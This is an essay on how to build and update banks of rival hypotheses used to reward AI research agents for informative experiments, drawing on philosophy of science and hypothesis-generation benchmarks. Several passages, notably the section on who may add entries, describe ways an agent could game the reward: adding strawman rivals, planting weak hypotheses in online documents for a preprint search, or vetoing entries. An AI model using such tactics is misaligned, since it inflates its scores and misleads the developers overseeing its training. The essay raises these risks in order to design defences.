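Ma and colleagues also tested 200 systems whose mechanism no permitted edit could express, including abrupt switches and certain kinds of memory. These cases are more like that of a developer whose bank lacks the true explanation. The full method rejected the starting class in 92.5 per cent of them. It reported that its library was insufficient in 88 per cent and supported a wrong model in 5.5 per cent. When the method chose edits and experiments separately, it recognised only 70 per cent of the insufficient libraries and supported a wrong model in 14 per cent of cases. With evenly spread experiments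 and a common diagnostic test, it recognised 42 per cent and supported a wrong model in 31 per cent. The choice of experiments therefore strongly affected whether the system noticed that its library was insufficient.

These results are encouraging for detecting a faulty list, but the setting is far from open research. All the systems are simulations that the method can run repeatedly, and each standard experiment returns 64 measurements with little noise. The edits come from a fixed grammar that Ma and colleagues wrote. The method can report that this grammar is insufficient, but it cannot invent a mechanism outside it. Detection is also harder when the wrong model is nearly right. The test rejected 93.9 per cent of models with a recoverable error but only 80.5 per cent of those with a weak error, and rejecting the latter took about twice as many experiments.

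### Rewarding experiments that could expose a faulty list

Developers could also reward the agent directly for experiments that might expose an error in the scored set. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* proposes a measure that they could use, expected discriminatory information. If p*(y | x) is the probability of a result under an assumed true model and p(y | x) is its probability under the model in use, then

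EDI(x) = Σ p*(y | x) log₂ [p*(y | x) / p(y | x)].

This is the average strength of the evidence the experiment would provide against the model in use if the assumed alternative were true. Unlike expected information gain, which concerns uncertainty within the model in use, this measure addresses errors in the model itself.

The experiment that provides the most information under a model can differ from the one that best reveals an error in the model. In one of the paper's simulated examples, an engineer models a system of springs as if it had one moving mass, when it has two. A sensor can record the first mass's velocity, its position, or a mixture. Velocity alone provides the most information under the one-mass model, but a mixture is better at revealing the second mass. The engineer has to decide how much information to give up for a better chance of finding the error.

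In the salmon example, the measure ranks the experiments correctly. If we assume the ozone product is the true cause, experiment 2 scores 2.5 bits, because the scored set gives death a probability of 0.9 and the ozone product gives it 0.1. Experiment 1 scores less than 0.01 bits with updated weights. But this calculation already includes the rival that the bank is missing. The paper acknowledges that an engineer doesn't know the true model when designing the experiment. It therefore averages over a range of possible stiffnesses for one of the springs, but the engineer must still suspect a second mass to do this.

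The uninformative 50 per cent forecast worked in the sequential test, but using it in the reward to avoid this requirement would fail badly, because the agent would score highest for checking things that nobody doubts. Experiment 2 would score 0.74 bits, while putting healthy fish in clean water would score 2.3 bits. Under every hypothesis, the probability of death in clean water is 0.01, which is far from the 50 per cent forecast.

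An approach between the two extremes may work better. The edits that Ma and colleagues use describe common ways for an equation to be wrong, and a developer could write a similar list for causal explanations. One entry might be "a product of the suspected chemical does the damage, not the chemical itself". For 6PPD, that entry would suggest testing the pure chemical without ozone, even if nobody had thought of 6PPD-quinone. This is a proposal, and such a list would have gaps too.

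### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Suppose it is 2019, and nobody has run experiment 2. Every result so far is as probable under the ozone product as under 6PPD. Any calculation from those results and the listed hypotheses will therefore give the same answer whether or not such a rival exists. The sequential test will probably never reject the set, because 6PPD predicts the results well. The count of live rivals is zero, as it would be if 6PPD were correct.

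According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill warned in the nineteenth century that accounting for all the known facts does not make a hypothesis probably true. Two conflicting hypotheses sometimes do so, and there may be many more that nobody can imagine. Pierre Duhem later argued that an experiment refuting the theory that light consists of particles does not prove that it consists of waves, because it might be something else.

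Kyle Stanford used the history of science to support this worry in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, and called it the problem of unconceived alternatives. As Votsis summarises the argument in a review, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have such alternatives too. The argument concerns rivals that working scientists would take seriously, so the fact that philosophers can always invent contrived ones is no objection to it.

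Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, concludes that Stanford has not shown that present and future theories are likely to have plausible unconceived alternatives. He discusses the objection that individual scientists may fail to think of an alternative while science as a whole does not, and finds two replies to it unconvincing. At a 2007 symposium on Stanford's book, Chakravartty argued that a more selective realism, which accepts only some of what a successful theory claims, may be immune to the problem. The salmon case gives this some support, because the claim that 6PPD kills the fish turned out to be wrong, but the more cautious claim that something from tyres kills them survived.

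The most useful reply for a developer comes from Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*. He argues that failure to find a rival is good evidence that there is none if people would probably have found one. Let a be the proportion of theories of some type that have no equally well-supported rival, and let s be the probability that scientists would have found a rival if one existed. If they have not found one, the probability that there is none is

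1 / [1 + (1 − s)(1/a − 1)].

In Dellsén's example, only 20 per cent of theories have no serious rival, but when a rival exists, scientists find it 90 per cent of the time. A theory for which they have found no rival then has a 71 per cent chance of having none. So even if Stanford is right that most theories have had serious rivals, a theory may have none if a thorough search has failed to find one.

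Dellsén lists four things that affect s: how hard it is to think of alternatives in the field, how willing its scientists are to consider them, how many scientists there are and how skilled they are, and how long they have been considering the theory. All four may favour a theory that thousands of people have used for decades. If an agent proposed a hypothesis this morning, only the agent has considered it, and only for a few hours. If s is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the chance that the hypothesis has no rival falls from 71 to 22 per cent.

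Dellsén's reply is convincing for many established theories, but it makes the problem look worse for new hypotheses. If a hypothesis is not in the literature, a bank drawn from the literature does not reflect any search for its rivals. Finding no live rival in the bank is therefore very weak evidence that none exists, and should prompt a search. Developers could estimate s for their search procedure by testing it on old scientific disputes with the winning explanation removed, provided the model they use has not memorized the answer.

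### The catch-all

A system can at least allow for an incomplete list by adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true and assigning it a probability. This stops the scorer from treating 6PPD as almost certain merely because metals and hydrocarbons have failed.

The size of that probability is partly a guess, but Dellsén's formula can help estimate it. With a at 0.2 and s at 0.1, there is a 78 per cent chance that an equally well-supported rival exists. If there is one such rival and it is as plausible as 6PPD, it gets half the probability in those cases, so the catch-all should start at about 0.39. These values of a and s are only illustrative, and a developer would need evidence for both. The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, advised against giving it a number at all.

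The harder problem is that the catch-all makes no definite predictions. It covers the ozone product, which predicts that fish will survive experiment 2, and every other unlisted explanation, including some that predict the fish will die. To calculate the probability of death under the catch-all, the scorer would have to average over all these explanations, weighted by their plausibility, which it cannot do without knowing what they are.

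Suppose the catch-all has a weight of 0.2, and the listed hypotheses share the other 0.8 in the proportions the evidence supports. Experiment 2 then scores 0 bits if the catch-all is assumed to give death a probability of 0.9, and 0.36 bits if it is assumed to give 0.1. The evidence favours neither assumption.

Assuming a neutral 0.5 for every experiment does not solve this. Experiment 2 would earn 0.10 bits and experiment 1 would earn 0.16, so they would still be in the wrong order. The fish in clean water would earn 0.23 bits, more than either. A scorer should therefore exclude the catch-all from discrimination credit until someone can say what at least part of it predicts.

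The missing predictions also limit how the scorer can update its probabilities. After a new result, it can still calculate that 6PPD is 49 times as probable as metals, because the catch-all does not enter into that ratio. It cannot calculate the absolute probability of 6PPD, which depends on how well the unlisted explanations predicted the result. If someone names one of these explanations, the scorer can give it part of the catch-all's probability and treat it like any other hypothesis. Until then, the system should report only how the listed hypotheses compare, and state that the absolute probability of the leading one is unknown.

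## How should a bank be updated?

Developers can look for new entries in newly published papers, preprints, unpublished work, and the agent's own earlier research, or they can ask a language model to write candidates. The scorer must also assign each new entry a weight, and every change to the bank changes the agent's scores.

### Newly published papers

Medicine keeps the best records of how a summary of the literature ages. A systematic review gathers the research on one question using a method set in advance, and Cochrane, an international organisation, has published thousands of them on health care. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) traced 8,477 of these reviews in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*. Cochrane had never updated 64 per cent of them, and the median interval between updates for the rest was 57 months. Some of the reviews dated from 2024, so there had been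 little time to update them. Li and colleagues also warn that an old review is not necessarily out of date, because there may be no new studies to add.

Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, compared when reviews were updated with when new trials appeared. Of the 171 reviews they could check, 60 had new trials, and for 15 of these a trial had appeared within a year of the review. Even for those 15, the median time to an update was 25 months.

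New evidence often leaves a review's conclusions unchanged. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier studies in which only 3 to 9 per cent of updates to Cochrane reviews changed the results and conclusions. It argues that Cochrane's policy of updating every two years might therefore be too frequent for some reviews and too slow for others. In *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013) describe the alternative of monitoring each review for signs that it needs an update, which they first tried on 24 reviews. Developers could monitor a hypothesis bank in the same way and rebuild it only when a paper proposes a new explanation or reports a result that changes the number of live rivals.

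The medical figures are only a rough guide to banks, because most of these reviews estimate how well a treatment works and do not list competing explanations. A new paper can change a bank by proposing an explanation, which adds an entry, or by reporting a result, which changes the weights of existing entries. The artificial storm water tests of 2015 discredited both entries in the salmon bank without adding a third, so a developer who checked only for new explanations would not have noticed that the tests had made the bank stale.

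Refreshing that bank more often would not have repaired it in 2019. The ozone product entered the literature in the work that identified it as the poison, so even a daily refresh would have added the rival only once the question had been answered. New hypotheses often have this problem because other scientists cannot reply to an explanation that exists only in an agent's notes, though they may happen to publish a rival. Refreshing the bank therefore does little to raise s, the probability in Dellsén's formula that someone would have found a rival if one existed, because almost nobody is looking for one.

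Searching more widely may help more than searching more often. A wider search might find, for example, a paper on another subject that describes a harmless chemical with a toxic breakdown product. But someone would still have to work out that the same could be true of 6PPD, and the resulting entry would be a generated rival, not a published one.

### Preprints and unpublished work

Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, can bring an explanation into the bank months earlier, and published plans can do so even earlier. Cochrane authors publish a protocol before they complete a review, and Li and colleagues found a median gap of 26 months between the two. In a Cochrane protocol, authors state a question rather than an explanation, but researchers planning experiments often name the hypothesis they will test. A bank that included such plans could list some rival hypotheses well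 before any results appeared.

Other rival hypotheses are known only inside laboratories. The Copenhagen team in the enzyme dispute, for example, said it had four years of unpublished work. Developers could ask specialists which explanations they take seriously, although they may be reluctant to say.

A confidential entry might not stay confidential either. If the salmon bank contained the ozone product as a confidential entry, experiment 2 would earn credit, and an agent in training could learn from the reward alone to keep ozone out of the water.

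### The agent's own earlier research

An agent's earlier work can supply both results and hypotheses. Its results should change the weights, but other researchers have not checked them, and one failed experiment can make the weights much less accurate. If the purification in experiment 1 accidentally removes the poison and the fish survive, the odds in favour of 6PPD over each bank entry fall from 49:1 to about 5:1. With a stated factor of ten, metals and hydrocarbons both count as live again, and every later agent that uses the bank scores higher for testing them. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring a repeat of the experiment before its result changes a shared bank.

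Hypotheses the agent has abandoned can also be useful entries. The agent may have dropped one because of a result that later turned out to be wrong, or because another explanation fitted slightly better at the time. The developers should therefore archive abandoned hypotheses with their original predictions, so that the scorer can test them again when the evidence changes.

In training, different attempts at the same question may also produce different leading hypotheses. If one attempt favours 6PPD and another favours its ozone product, each hypothesis can serve as a rival to the other. In each attempt, the agent was trying to support its hypothesis, so it had less reason to make that hypothesis weak. This is a proposal, and it would probably become less useful as training made the attempts more alike.

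### Candidates written on demand

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent, from August 2026, asks a language model for new hypotheses when its current ones predict badly. The hypotheses are equations with adjustable parameters, kept in a weighted pool. As experiments come in, the agent checks how well the best equation predicts a new result, how well it fits all the data, or both. If the error is too large, it sends the language model the data and, where available, the current pool and details of the misfit. A numerical program then fits the new equations, weights all the candidates, and discards the lowest-ranked ones if the pool is over its limit. The agent can also shrink the pool when one equation has most of the weight and a small error, though Murphy acknowledges that this may discard an equation that would have been useful later.

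One test used ChemBench, a set of simulated enzyme reactions in which the agent must find a formula for the reaction rate. The agent started with three measurements, nine textbook mechanisms and up to 12 proposals from the language model, then chose 22 more measurements. It needed substantially fewer measurements to predict well than either LLM-AutoSciLab or a language model that predicted the results directly. In one illustrated run, a poor fit triggered requests for new candidates at steps 6 and 15, and the second request produced an equation that sharply reduced the error.

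The method doesn't always find the right form. In one of Murphy's examples, the true rate followed a power law, but after 15 measurements the agent had chosen a curve that levels off. Its error was 0.115, more than twice the pass mark of 0.05, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed with 0.018. Murphy's agent did better on a more complicated law, with an error of 0.033 compared with 0.750 for LLM-AutoSciLab. The two systems differ in several ways, so the overall comparison doesn't measure how much the new candidates contributed.

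In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) request new candidates after every experiment, whether or not the current ones fit. Their system starts with 12 equations from a language model and requests three more in each round. It fits the new equations to all the data so far and keeps up to 12 equations with the highest model evidence. Model evidence is the probability of the data under an equation, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This average penalises an equation that can fit almost anything, because most of its parameter values predict the data badly. Every fifth round, the language model may nominate up to two discarded equations for reconsideration.

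The system had the lowest final prediction error on all four simulated benchmarks that Yuh and colleagues used. It also recovered the exact form of the true equation more often than LLM-AutoSciLab, which never did so on three of the benchmarks. In most tasks the language model was given only anonymous variables, which made it harder to recognise a textbook law. In one run, the initial pool lacked the true equation, and the language model supplied it after nine observations. Another candidate later overtook it for a while. A system that kept only its leading candidate would have lost the true equation at that point, but this one kept it in the pool, and it regained the lead.

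Yuh and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing among the candidates. In 217 runs, they gave each method the same data and the same 12 equations, one of which was correct. The language model picked the correct equation 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for model evidence. Model evidence did better on BoxingGym, a benchmark that includes ecological and statistical processes, with 63.0 per cent against the language model's 18.5 per cent. It did worse on NewtonBench, which uses altered physical laws, with 78.6 per cent against 90.0 per cent. These results give moderate support for letting a separate program weight the entries that a language model writes for a bank.

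A bank can stay stale if the system requests new hypotheses only after a large prediction error. In the 2019 salmon example, 6PPD predicts the existing results well, so such a system would not request another explanation. It might even shrink its pool, because one hypothesis has nearly all the weight. A system that requests hypotheses after every experiment has a chance of receiving the ozone product, which would fit as well as 6PPD, stay in the pool and make experiment 2 valuable. The misfit reports that help the language model elsewhere would not help here, because there is no misfit. The benchmarks don't isolate cases like this, so they don't show how often a language model would propose the missing hypothesis.

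Both systems use the pool to choose experiments and make predictions, not to reward an agent in training. They show that a pool can grow during research and still guide experiments well, at least when the hypotheses are equations and the experiments are simulations.

### The weight of a new entry

Bayes' rule moves probability between the hypotheses already in the bank. It cannot add a new one, because a missing hypothesis has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose a second rule for adding hypotheses, as part of what they call open-minded Bayesianism. A new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, which covers every hypothesis not yet listed, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

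Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.2. Someone then proposes C, and the scorer gives it half of the catch-all's share. These figures are only illustrative, because Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with Shimony that the catch-all should have no definite value. They propose reasoning only about the listed hypotheses most of the time and bringing in the catch-all when the list changes.

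| Hypothesis | Before C | After C | Share of the list, ignoring old results | Share of the list, counting one old result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| C | – | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | – |

The last column assumes that an earlier result had a probability of 0.2 under A and B, and 0.8 under C. This multiplies C's weight relative to the others by four, so its share of the list triples from 0.11 to 0.33. A is still five-thirds as probable as B.

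Counting old results when a new hypothesis is added can change which hypothesis ranks first, as Wenmackers and Romeijn show with a restaurant inspection. An inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours a careless kitchen by 3.2 million to 1. The inspector then realises that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. The five positive results have a probability of 1 if the strips are contaminated and 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless. If the two explanations were equally plausible before the tests, the results now favour contaminated strips by 3,125 to 1.

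The inspector's two original hypotheses resemble a stale bank because they made the careless kitchen look almost certain. But the inspector could see that the strips were the better explanation without a new experiment. A scorer that didn't count the old results would have ignored strong evidence for the new hypothesis.

### Newcomers that fit the past too well

Counting old results as evidence for a new hypothesis is risky because someone who already knows the results can write the hypothesis to match them. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that endlessly adding such hypotheses can keep a learner from reaching the truth, even if the true hypothesis is among those being considered.

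Suppose a coin is fair and the hypothesis that it is fair has a probability of 0.8. The catch-all has the other 0.2, and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains in it, so the tenth gets only about 0.0002. The philosopher John Earman worried that later hypotheses would start with too little probability to compete. But if someone writes the tenth hypothesis after 12 tosses and makes it imply exactly those 12 results, it gives them a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them 1 in 4,096. After updating on the tosses, the two hypotheses are equally probable.

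If the new hypothesis also gives the next toss a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, the learner's forecast rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Later tosses will probably discredit that hypothesis, but by then another can take its place. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this can continue for ever, as long as the gaps between new hypotheses are long enough for the data to count against the earlier ones. Limiting the starting probability of new hypotheses does not solve the problem, because a perfect fit to a long record can outweigh almost any such limit.

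The learner converges on the truth if the number of additions has a finite limit. This theoretical guarantee doesn't help much in a research project with 30 experiments, since the damage in the coin example takes only 12.

Their remedy is for the scorer to treat a newcomer as if it had predicted the past results exactly as well as the list did at the time, so that it gains no advantage from old data. Its weight on entry is then the share it takes, as in the "ignoring old results" column above, and it can gain on the others only by predicting later results better. Combined with a limited total share for newcomers, this restores the guarantee that the learner's forecasts of the next result converge on the correct ones once the true hypothesis is on the list. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether the same holds for forecasts of the whole future.

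The remedy also penalises new hypotheses that are added in good faith. The inspector would have to test more dishes before believing that the strips were contaminated. The ozone product would get no credit for explaining why real road runoff kills salmon, although 6PPD has already had credit for the same fact. Discrimination credit suffers less than one might expect. If the ozone product enters the salmon bank with one ninth of the weight and no credit for old results, and the updated weights of the other three hypotheses keep their ratios, experiment 2 scores 0.23 bits and experiment 1 scores 0.08, which is the right order. A new hypothesis can redirect the reward even if its weight is inaccurate, as long as the weight isn't tiny.

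A compromise would be to record the date of each hypothesis and count only results that came afterwards. An explanation from a 2012 paper would get credit for predicting a 2015 experiment, because nobody could have known the outcome in 2012. An explanation that a language model wrote today would get no credit for any existing result, because the model may have read about it. A careful developer would apply the same rule to the leading hypothesis, since the agent may have fitted that to old data too.

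Yuh and colleagues take the opposite approach and score every new hypothesis on all past data. This is less dangerous in their setting, because each hypothesis is an equation with at most six coefficients and 15 operators, and model evidence penalises flexibility. A hypothesis in prose has no such limits, so its author can add an exception for every awkward result, and a language model that estimates its predictions may not penalise the exceptions.

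### Changing the bank during training

Updating a bank changes the reward for the same behaviour. If the developers added the ozone product to the salmon bank on Monday night, running experiment 2 would earn an agent nothing on Monday and the highest available reward on Tuesday.

Scoring some attempts in a GRPO group with the old bank and others with the new one would be a serious mistake. GRPO compares each attempt's score with those of the rest of its group, so training would partly reinforce attempts because of which version scored them. Developers should therefore number each version of the bank and use the same one for every attempt in a group. Freezing one version for a whole training run is simpler, but the bank has more time to go stale if the run is long.

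Developers also need rescoring to tell whether the agent is improving. Suppose its average credit is 0.40 bits before an update and 0.30 bits afterwards. The agent may have become worse at choosing experiments, or the new bank may give less credit for the same choices. If the developers rescore the earlier attempts with the new bank and get an average of 0.22 bits, the agent has improved. They can do this only if they stored each experiment, its result, and the leading hypothesis with its predictions. They must also work out what the new entry predicts for each stored experiment. That would be quick for equations, but for prose hypotheses it could take thousands of calls to a language model.

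Rescoring corrects the scores of past attempts but doesn't undo the agent's training on the old scores. If the old bank rewarded experiments like experiment 1, training has already made them more likely. The developers can use the rescored attempts to see which habits the old bank encouraged and then train against them, or they can return to a copy of the model saved before the bank went stale.

Adding hypotheses in the middle of a research project can also inflate an agent's score, because each addition brings new uncertainty for the agent to resolve. With a fixed list, the average total credit cannot exceed the uncertainty at the start. Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses and runs a decisive experiment, which earns one bit. If the scorer then adds a new hypothesis with half the total weight, the agent can earn another bit by deciding between it and the remaining one.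 After ten such additions and experiments, its total is 11 bits. If all 12 hypotheses had been on the list from the start with equal weight, the average total could not have exceeded 3.6 bits. An agent could therefore earn more by getting hypotheses added one at a time than by considering them together.

One answer is to let the bank grow during the project but calculate the reward only at the end, scoring every experiment against the final version. That removes the bonus for late additions and gives early experiments credit for ruling out rivals that nobody had yet listed. However, an agent that can add entries could raise the scores of its past experiments by proposing hypotheses that those experiments have already refuted.

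Training with an evolving rubric (a list of criteria for grading answers) raises a similar issue, because the same answer can get a different score after developers revise the rubric. When a grader adds up points, a new criterion changes the score only by its own points, whereas a new bank entry affects the credit for every experiment because the weights have to add up to 1. Adding the ozone product to the salmon bank with as much weight as 6PPD cuts the credit for experiment 1 from 0.09 to 0.05 bits, although both hypotheses predict the same result. Methods that work for rubrics may therefore need changes to work for banks. Nobody appears to have trained a research agent on a bank that changes, so versioning, rescoring and end-of-project scoring are all proposals.

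### Who may add entries

If the agent can add entries freely, it can exploit the strawman loophole again. Realistic weights reduce the reward for refuting one weak rival, but they don't stop the agent from adding many. An experiment that rules out a single rival whose probability is 0.01 scores at most 0.08 bits. If there are ten such rivals and the leading hypothesis has the remaining 0.90 probability, an experiment that rules out all ten scores 0.47 bits.

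A shared limit would close this gap. If the agent's entries together can hold at most 0.01 of the weight, an experiment that rules them all out scores at most 0.08 bits, however many entries there are. Sterkenburg and de Heide limit the total share for newcomers for a different reason, but the same method works here. However, the limit would also suppress a strong rival from the agent, so an entry needs a way to gain its full weight.

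The agent should not decide which entries to add to the bank. A separate model could do this, with the developers checking its work. It could admit only entries that increase the number of live rivals. The agent should not supply the probabilities for this check, because it could make a weak rival appear to fit. Nor should it be able to veto an entry, especially if its developers reward it when its leading hypothesis survives.

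The bank should record who proposed each entry. The developers can then recalculate an agent's credit without the entries it proposed itself. If most of the credit disappears, either the agent found important rival hypotheses that everyone else had missed, or it has been refuting strawmen. Someone who reads the entries should usually be able to tell which.

An automatic search for preprints could give the agent another way to influence the bank. An agent with internet access could post a document containing weak rival hypotheses and wait for the search to find it. The simplest defence is to accept only documents that predate the research project, or to have a person approve later ones.

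## Can language models write serious rivals?

If a bank holds no live rival to the agent's leading hypothesis, a language model can write one in seconds. Generated rivals could replace a bank if they met three requirements. They would have to cover the plausible explanations, or at least include one that changes which experiment scores highest. They would have to fit the existing evidence about as well as the leading hypothesis. And they would have to come from a source independent of the agent, whose score rises when a rival is easy to refute. Researchers have measured coverage and fit, mostly in simulations, but the evidence on independence is more indirect.

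### Coverage in puzzles with a complete answer key

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody can list every plausible explanation of a real phenomenon. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the observations. In the network puzzle, a model receives data on which nodes respond when someone disturbs a given node, and proposes causal diagrams that would produce those responses. In the block puzzle, it receives a top view showing which squares of a grid are occupied, and proposes stacks of blocks that would look the same from above. In the genetics puzzle, it receives data on which combinations of two parental traits produce a trait in the offspring, and proposes logical formulas for the rule.

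A model gets as many attempts as there are valid hypotheses. Its recovery rate is the share of those hypotheses that it finds.

| Model | Networks, six nodes | Networks, 160 valid | Blocks, 27 valid | Blocks, 125 valid | Genetics, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 71.2% | 98.8% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 72.4% | 95.1% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 99.8% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
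| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | – | 85.2% | – | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | – | 48.7% | – | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | – | 14.3% | – | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | – | 6.0% | – | 11.0% |

Chen and colleagues gave the larger network and block puzzles only to the three models that had almost solved the smaller ones. Every proposal from these three was still valid, so they lost coverage only because they repeated proposals. A developer who checked each generated rival separately would find no errors, but the set would be missing between a fifth and two fifths of the possibilities. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

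More attempts help little if a model has strong favourites. Suppose that K of the valid hypotheses are favourites and that each attempt produces one of them with probability α. After N independent attempts, the expected number of different valid hypotheses is at most

K + N(1 − α).

If 100 hypotheses are valid and a model spends 99 per cent of its attempts on five favourites, it will find at most six on average in 100 attempts and at most 15 in 1,000. A model that chose evenly would find about 63 in 100 attempts. The best models in the table exceed that rate because their prompt includes their earlier proposals, which helps them avoid repeats. Chen and colleagues tripled the number of attempts on the hardest genetics puzzles. Recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4, but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and by 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

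The models favoured simple hypotheses. In one genetics test, formulas with more than three logical operators made up about 37 per cent of the valid set, and none of the seven models found any of them. Asking for formulas of each length in turn helped four models find some of the longer ones, and Grok 4 found 17 per cent of them. But the same method cut DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery from 25.6 to 6.4 per cent. It also divided the attempts between lengths according to the answer key, which a scientist would not have. A bias towards simplicity would matter in the salmon example because the ozone product explanation has an extra step, in which 6PPD reacts with ozone to form the chemical that kills the fish.

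The genetics scores probably exaggerate the problem for discrimination credit. Two yes-or-no traits have four combinations, so only 16 patterns of prediction are possible. Chen and colleagues merge formulas that differ trivially, for example in the order of their terms, but count many others separately even though they always give the same answer. A scorer would treat those as one rival. The block puzzle is a better guide because different arrangements would look different from the side.

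A scorer also doesn't need every valid hypothesis. In the salmon example, one live rival that predicts survival in experiment 2 would be enough to give that experiment credit. If there were three such rivals and a model missed hypotheses at random, a recovery rate of 71 per cent would leave only a 2 per cent chance of missing all three. But models miss complex hypotheses far more often than simple ones, so a model could easily miss every useful rival if they are all complex.

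### Similar ideas and missing nulls

Unlike real research, these puzzles specify the form a hypothesis must take. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the question and background of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but withheld the preprints' own hypotheses. Nineteen models answered without reasoning first, five were reasoning models, and two were research agents that could search the web. The preprints' authors then judged the answers, with 6,749 scientists supplying 25,139 sets of ratings.

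Hypotheses from the non-reasoning models were more alike than those from any other group. The reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range, though Bao and colleagues could not establish how that range compared with the scientists'. They measured similarity with embeddings, which reflect a text's meaning only roughly, so a wider range on this measure does not necessarily mean a wider range of predictions.

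The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Scientists seldom proposed them either, but every model, including the two with web search, did so even less often. Bao and colleagues say this is probably because scientists publish far more positive findings than null ones, so the models' training data contains few null findings.

A null claim can be part of the rival hypothesis that a stale bank lacks. For example, "something else in tyres kills the fish, and 6PPD has no effect" fits the evidence available in 2019 and predicts that fish will survive experiment 2, without anyone having to think of ozone. One proposal is for developers to have a program deny the central claim of every leading hypothesis, then ask a model to complete the denial with the best remaining explanation. The scorer would still have to check the result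 against the evidence, because anyone can deny a well-supported hypothesis.

### Finding hypotheses in data

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests coverage and fit together. It has 15 simulated data tables on subjects such as health, education and finance, with 351 hypotheses planted in them. The agent receives a table with 53 to 65 variables and up to 10 million rows, and an outcome to explain, such as whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days. Nobody tells it which variables matter or how many hypotheses to find. A program then tests each hypothesis the agent proposes by changing the relevant variables in the hidden simulation and checking whether the outcome changes as predicted.

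| Method, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proposals that passed the check | Planted hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|
| Model with data summaries and 1,000 rows, unable to run code | 18% | 33% |
| ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning and code | 9% | 16% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 31% | 39% |
| HypAgent, the benchmark's own agent | 47% | 51% |

A rival would face an easier test than these proposals did. It has to fit the evidence so far, but it may well be false. The proposals had to be true and to state the size of the effect to within 10 per cent. In *HypoSpace*, where a hypothesis only had to match the observations, the best models scored 100 per cent on networks and blocks, but GPT-5's validity fell to 65 per cent on the hardest genetics puzzles.

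HypAgent missed 172 of the planted hypotheses. In 53 cases, it never identified the relevant variable. In the other 119, about seven in ten misses, it found a relevant variable but described the wrong kind of relationship (87 cases) or the wrong size of effect (32 cases). An agent that blamed 6PPD when its reaction product was responsible would make a similar mistake, and a rival hypothesis that corrected it would need to propose a different mechanism for the same chemical.

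The most important part of HypAgent was refinement, in which the model runs up to ten analyses to work out the details of a hypothesis and check whether other variables explain the pattern. Without refinement, HypAgent found only 15 per cent of the planted hypotheses, down from 51 per cent. A model that writes rival hypotheses should probably test its drafts against existing results in the same way before submitting them.

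Copying another part of HypAgent would hinder a search for rivals. After accepting a hypothesis, the agent subtracts the variation it explains and looks for causes of what remains. Removing this step increased duplicates by 69 per cent and lowered the share of hypotheses found by 12 percentage points. The step works because all the planted hypotheses can be true together, but a rival explains the same facts as the leading hypothesis. If the agent attributes the salmon deaths to 6PPD and subtracts them, no deaths remain for the ozone product to explain. To find rivals, a model should keep all the evidence and exclude the leading hypothesis from its answers.

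### Getting agents to use rivals

A serious rival does little good if the agent ignores results that support it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific areas, from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in a solution. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds (programs that format a model's prompts, run its tools and return the results). A language model labelled the steps in each run, such as stating a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief.

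In 68 per cent of runs, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised its belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent of runs, and it ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 per cent.

These figures include tasks in which the agent mainly had to follow a procedure. It ignored evidence in 82 per cent of runs on those tasks, compared with 60 per cent on tasks that required it to test hypotheses. Some runs may never have produced a result that contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so the agent may have responded to actual refutations more than 26 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, produced the labels.

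Better instructions may not fix this. In a statistical model of success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents the first steps of a successful run. This helped with some procedural tasks, but agents got better at chemical analysis and at identifying molecules from spectra only when they received nearly the whole solution.

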